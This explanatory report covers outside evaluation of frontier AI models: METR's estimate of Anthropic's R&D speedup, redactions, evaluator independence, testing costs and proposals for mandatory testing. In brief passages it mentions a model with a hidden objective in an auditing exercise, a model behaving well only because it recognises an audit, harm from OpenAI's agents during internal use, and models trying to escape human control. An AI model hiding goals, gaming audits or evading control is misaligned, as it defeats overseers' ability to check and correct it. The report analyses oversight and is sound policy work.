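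Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team did the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on test results, computing power, staffing and AI use. However, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

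METR took no payment from Anthropic but did accept free use of its models, mostly to analyse data.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate based on Anthropic's own index of test scores was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

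Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, but METR could say when this happened and whether its conclusions depended on the missing material. METR could also state its main conclusions freely. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help other AI developers move faster.

METR's right to disclose redactions is valuable because readers might otherwise think the published evidence was complete, but it doesn't let them check the conclusion. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently. Letting a second group review the same evidence privately would test this.

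### Whether METR is independent enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, written before the assessment came out, that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

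In May, METR (2026) argued that Anthropic's February report on risks from automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR found that the staff survey the report relied on was small and its questions were too coarse.

In November METR disagreed with Anthropic again. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for research accelerated by AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The timing doesn't prove that METR's review prompted this statement.

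So METR is willing to contradict Anthropic in public, despite their social ties. But Gyges's point about authority still holds, because METR could not make Anthropic change its assessment and needs Anthropic's consent to return.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Using several evaluators reduces reliance on any one group's judgement, provided that they see the same evidence and can publish without one another's approval.

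The access an evaluator needs depends on the question. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the model's training data, and the team without them failed. An auditor could check whether the payroll agent's payments were correct using only the employer's records, but would need much deeper access to find out whether the model behaved well only because it recognised the audit.

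### Who can afford to check

Evaluators who don't receive free access have to pay for their tests. On Hugging Face, the EvalEval Coalition calls this cost an "accountability barrier" for academics, government safety institutes and journalists. It estimates that running a benchmark such as PaperBench three times on each of six models would cost more than $150,000. If only AI developers can afford reliable results, they will in effect decide what the public knows about their own models.

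Cost is a real barrier to broad comparisons on expensive tasks, but it is a lower barrier to testing a single agent. At the average price on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the 3,000 runs needed to rule out a failure rate above one in a thousand would cost about $5,500. A university could afford that, but it would have more trouble getting the employer's permission, a copy of the payroll system and enough realistic tasks.

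Most outsiders cannot afford detailed investigations. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face break-in, for example, used about $400,000 in API credits. Developers can provide free credits, but they can also withdraw them. A public fund or a levy on all developers would avoid relying on these gifts. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 proposal, says governments and industry should set standards for independent evaluators and ensure they have funding and access.

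The EvalEval Coalition wants evaluators to share detailed results so that they don't pay repeatedly for the same test. A developer, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same model on the same benchmark, and most publish only a final score. One full PaperBench evaluation costs about $9,500, so four separate runs cost about $38,000. If the first team published its full records in a shared format, the other three could spend their combined $28,500 or so on new tests. The coalition has built such a format, called Every Eval Ever, and argues that reusing each expensive result even once would save more than all the methods for shrinking tests.

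If the developer runs the first test and everyone else reuses its records, no outsider has checked that the records are genuine or complete. To verify this, outsiders would need to repeat a random part of the test. Sharing also helps less with a company's private agent, because its traces contain personal data, which also stops the employer from sending them to the builder.

### Proposals to make outside testing mandatory

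Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes that the law require what Anthropic has so far done voluntarily. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the details:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they begin to train a frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test frontier models for risks such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.
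- The government could block a release, and also internal training or use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- Rules would limit how quickly AI can be used to improve AI, and how quickly the industry's capabilities advance.

This would let a government block an agent's release over the company's objection. A company's own release check stops an agent only if the company respects the result. The requirement would also apply earlier than most rules do, which matters because a model can cause harm during training or internal use, as OpenAI's agents did in July. Amodei argues that voluntary commitments can't achieve this, since "all it takes is the defection of one company".

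The plan covers developers of frontier models. It would give the payroll company better evidence about the model it rents, but nobody would test the company's own instructions, tools and permissions.

Anyone with the power to block a model also needs a way to decide when the risk is unacceptable. METR's assessment suggests this could be hard. If a law had set the limit at 1.5 times the earlier rate of progress, METR's central estimate would be above it, but some reasonable analyses of the same data would give estimates below it. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Such a process would settle who decides and how a company can appeal, but it wouldn't make the measurement more certain.

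Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". An auditor needs a clear claim to check, and AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about safety. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Cotra proposes making the evidence public so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards. This proposal conflicts directly with Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report. Letting several evaluators see the private evidence is a compromise, but everyone else still has to rely on their judgement.

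OpenAI's proposals have a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's suggested framework gave far more detail on stopping US states from making their own rules (preemption) than on measurement methods, thresholds or the institutions that would assess models. Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, opposes Amodei's plan. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* reported his view that developers are responsible for safety and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". In December, Axios' *AI leaders beg* reported that he called the November plan "regulatory capture", which means companies shaping regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting requirements that smaller rivals can't afford.

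Anthropic has an interest in mandatory testing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) made a related point about Amodei's earlier essay, noting that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mandatory testing has fixed costs, and a company with thousands of staff can host embedded evaluators more easily than one with fifty. Lawmakers could reduce this advantage by applying the duties only above a set capability level and by funding the tests publicly.

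Karpf and Sacks both distrust Amodei's plans but draw nearly opposite conclusions. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself at all, while Sacks would leave safety to developers. If the worry is that companies write rules to suit themselves, letting each company judge its own safety doesn't address it. That worry is a stronger objection to letting Anthropic design the tests or choose the testers than to outside testing itself.

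Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything they passed, and that a bipartisan majority large enough to override the veto was possible but unlikely.
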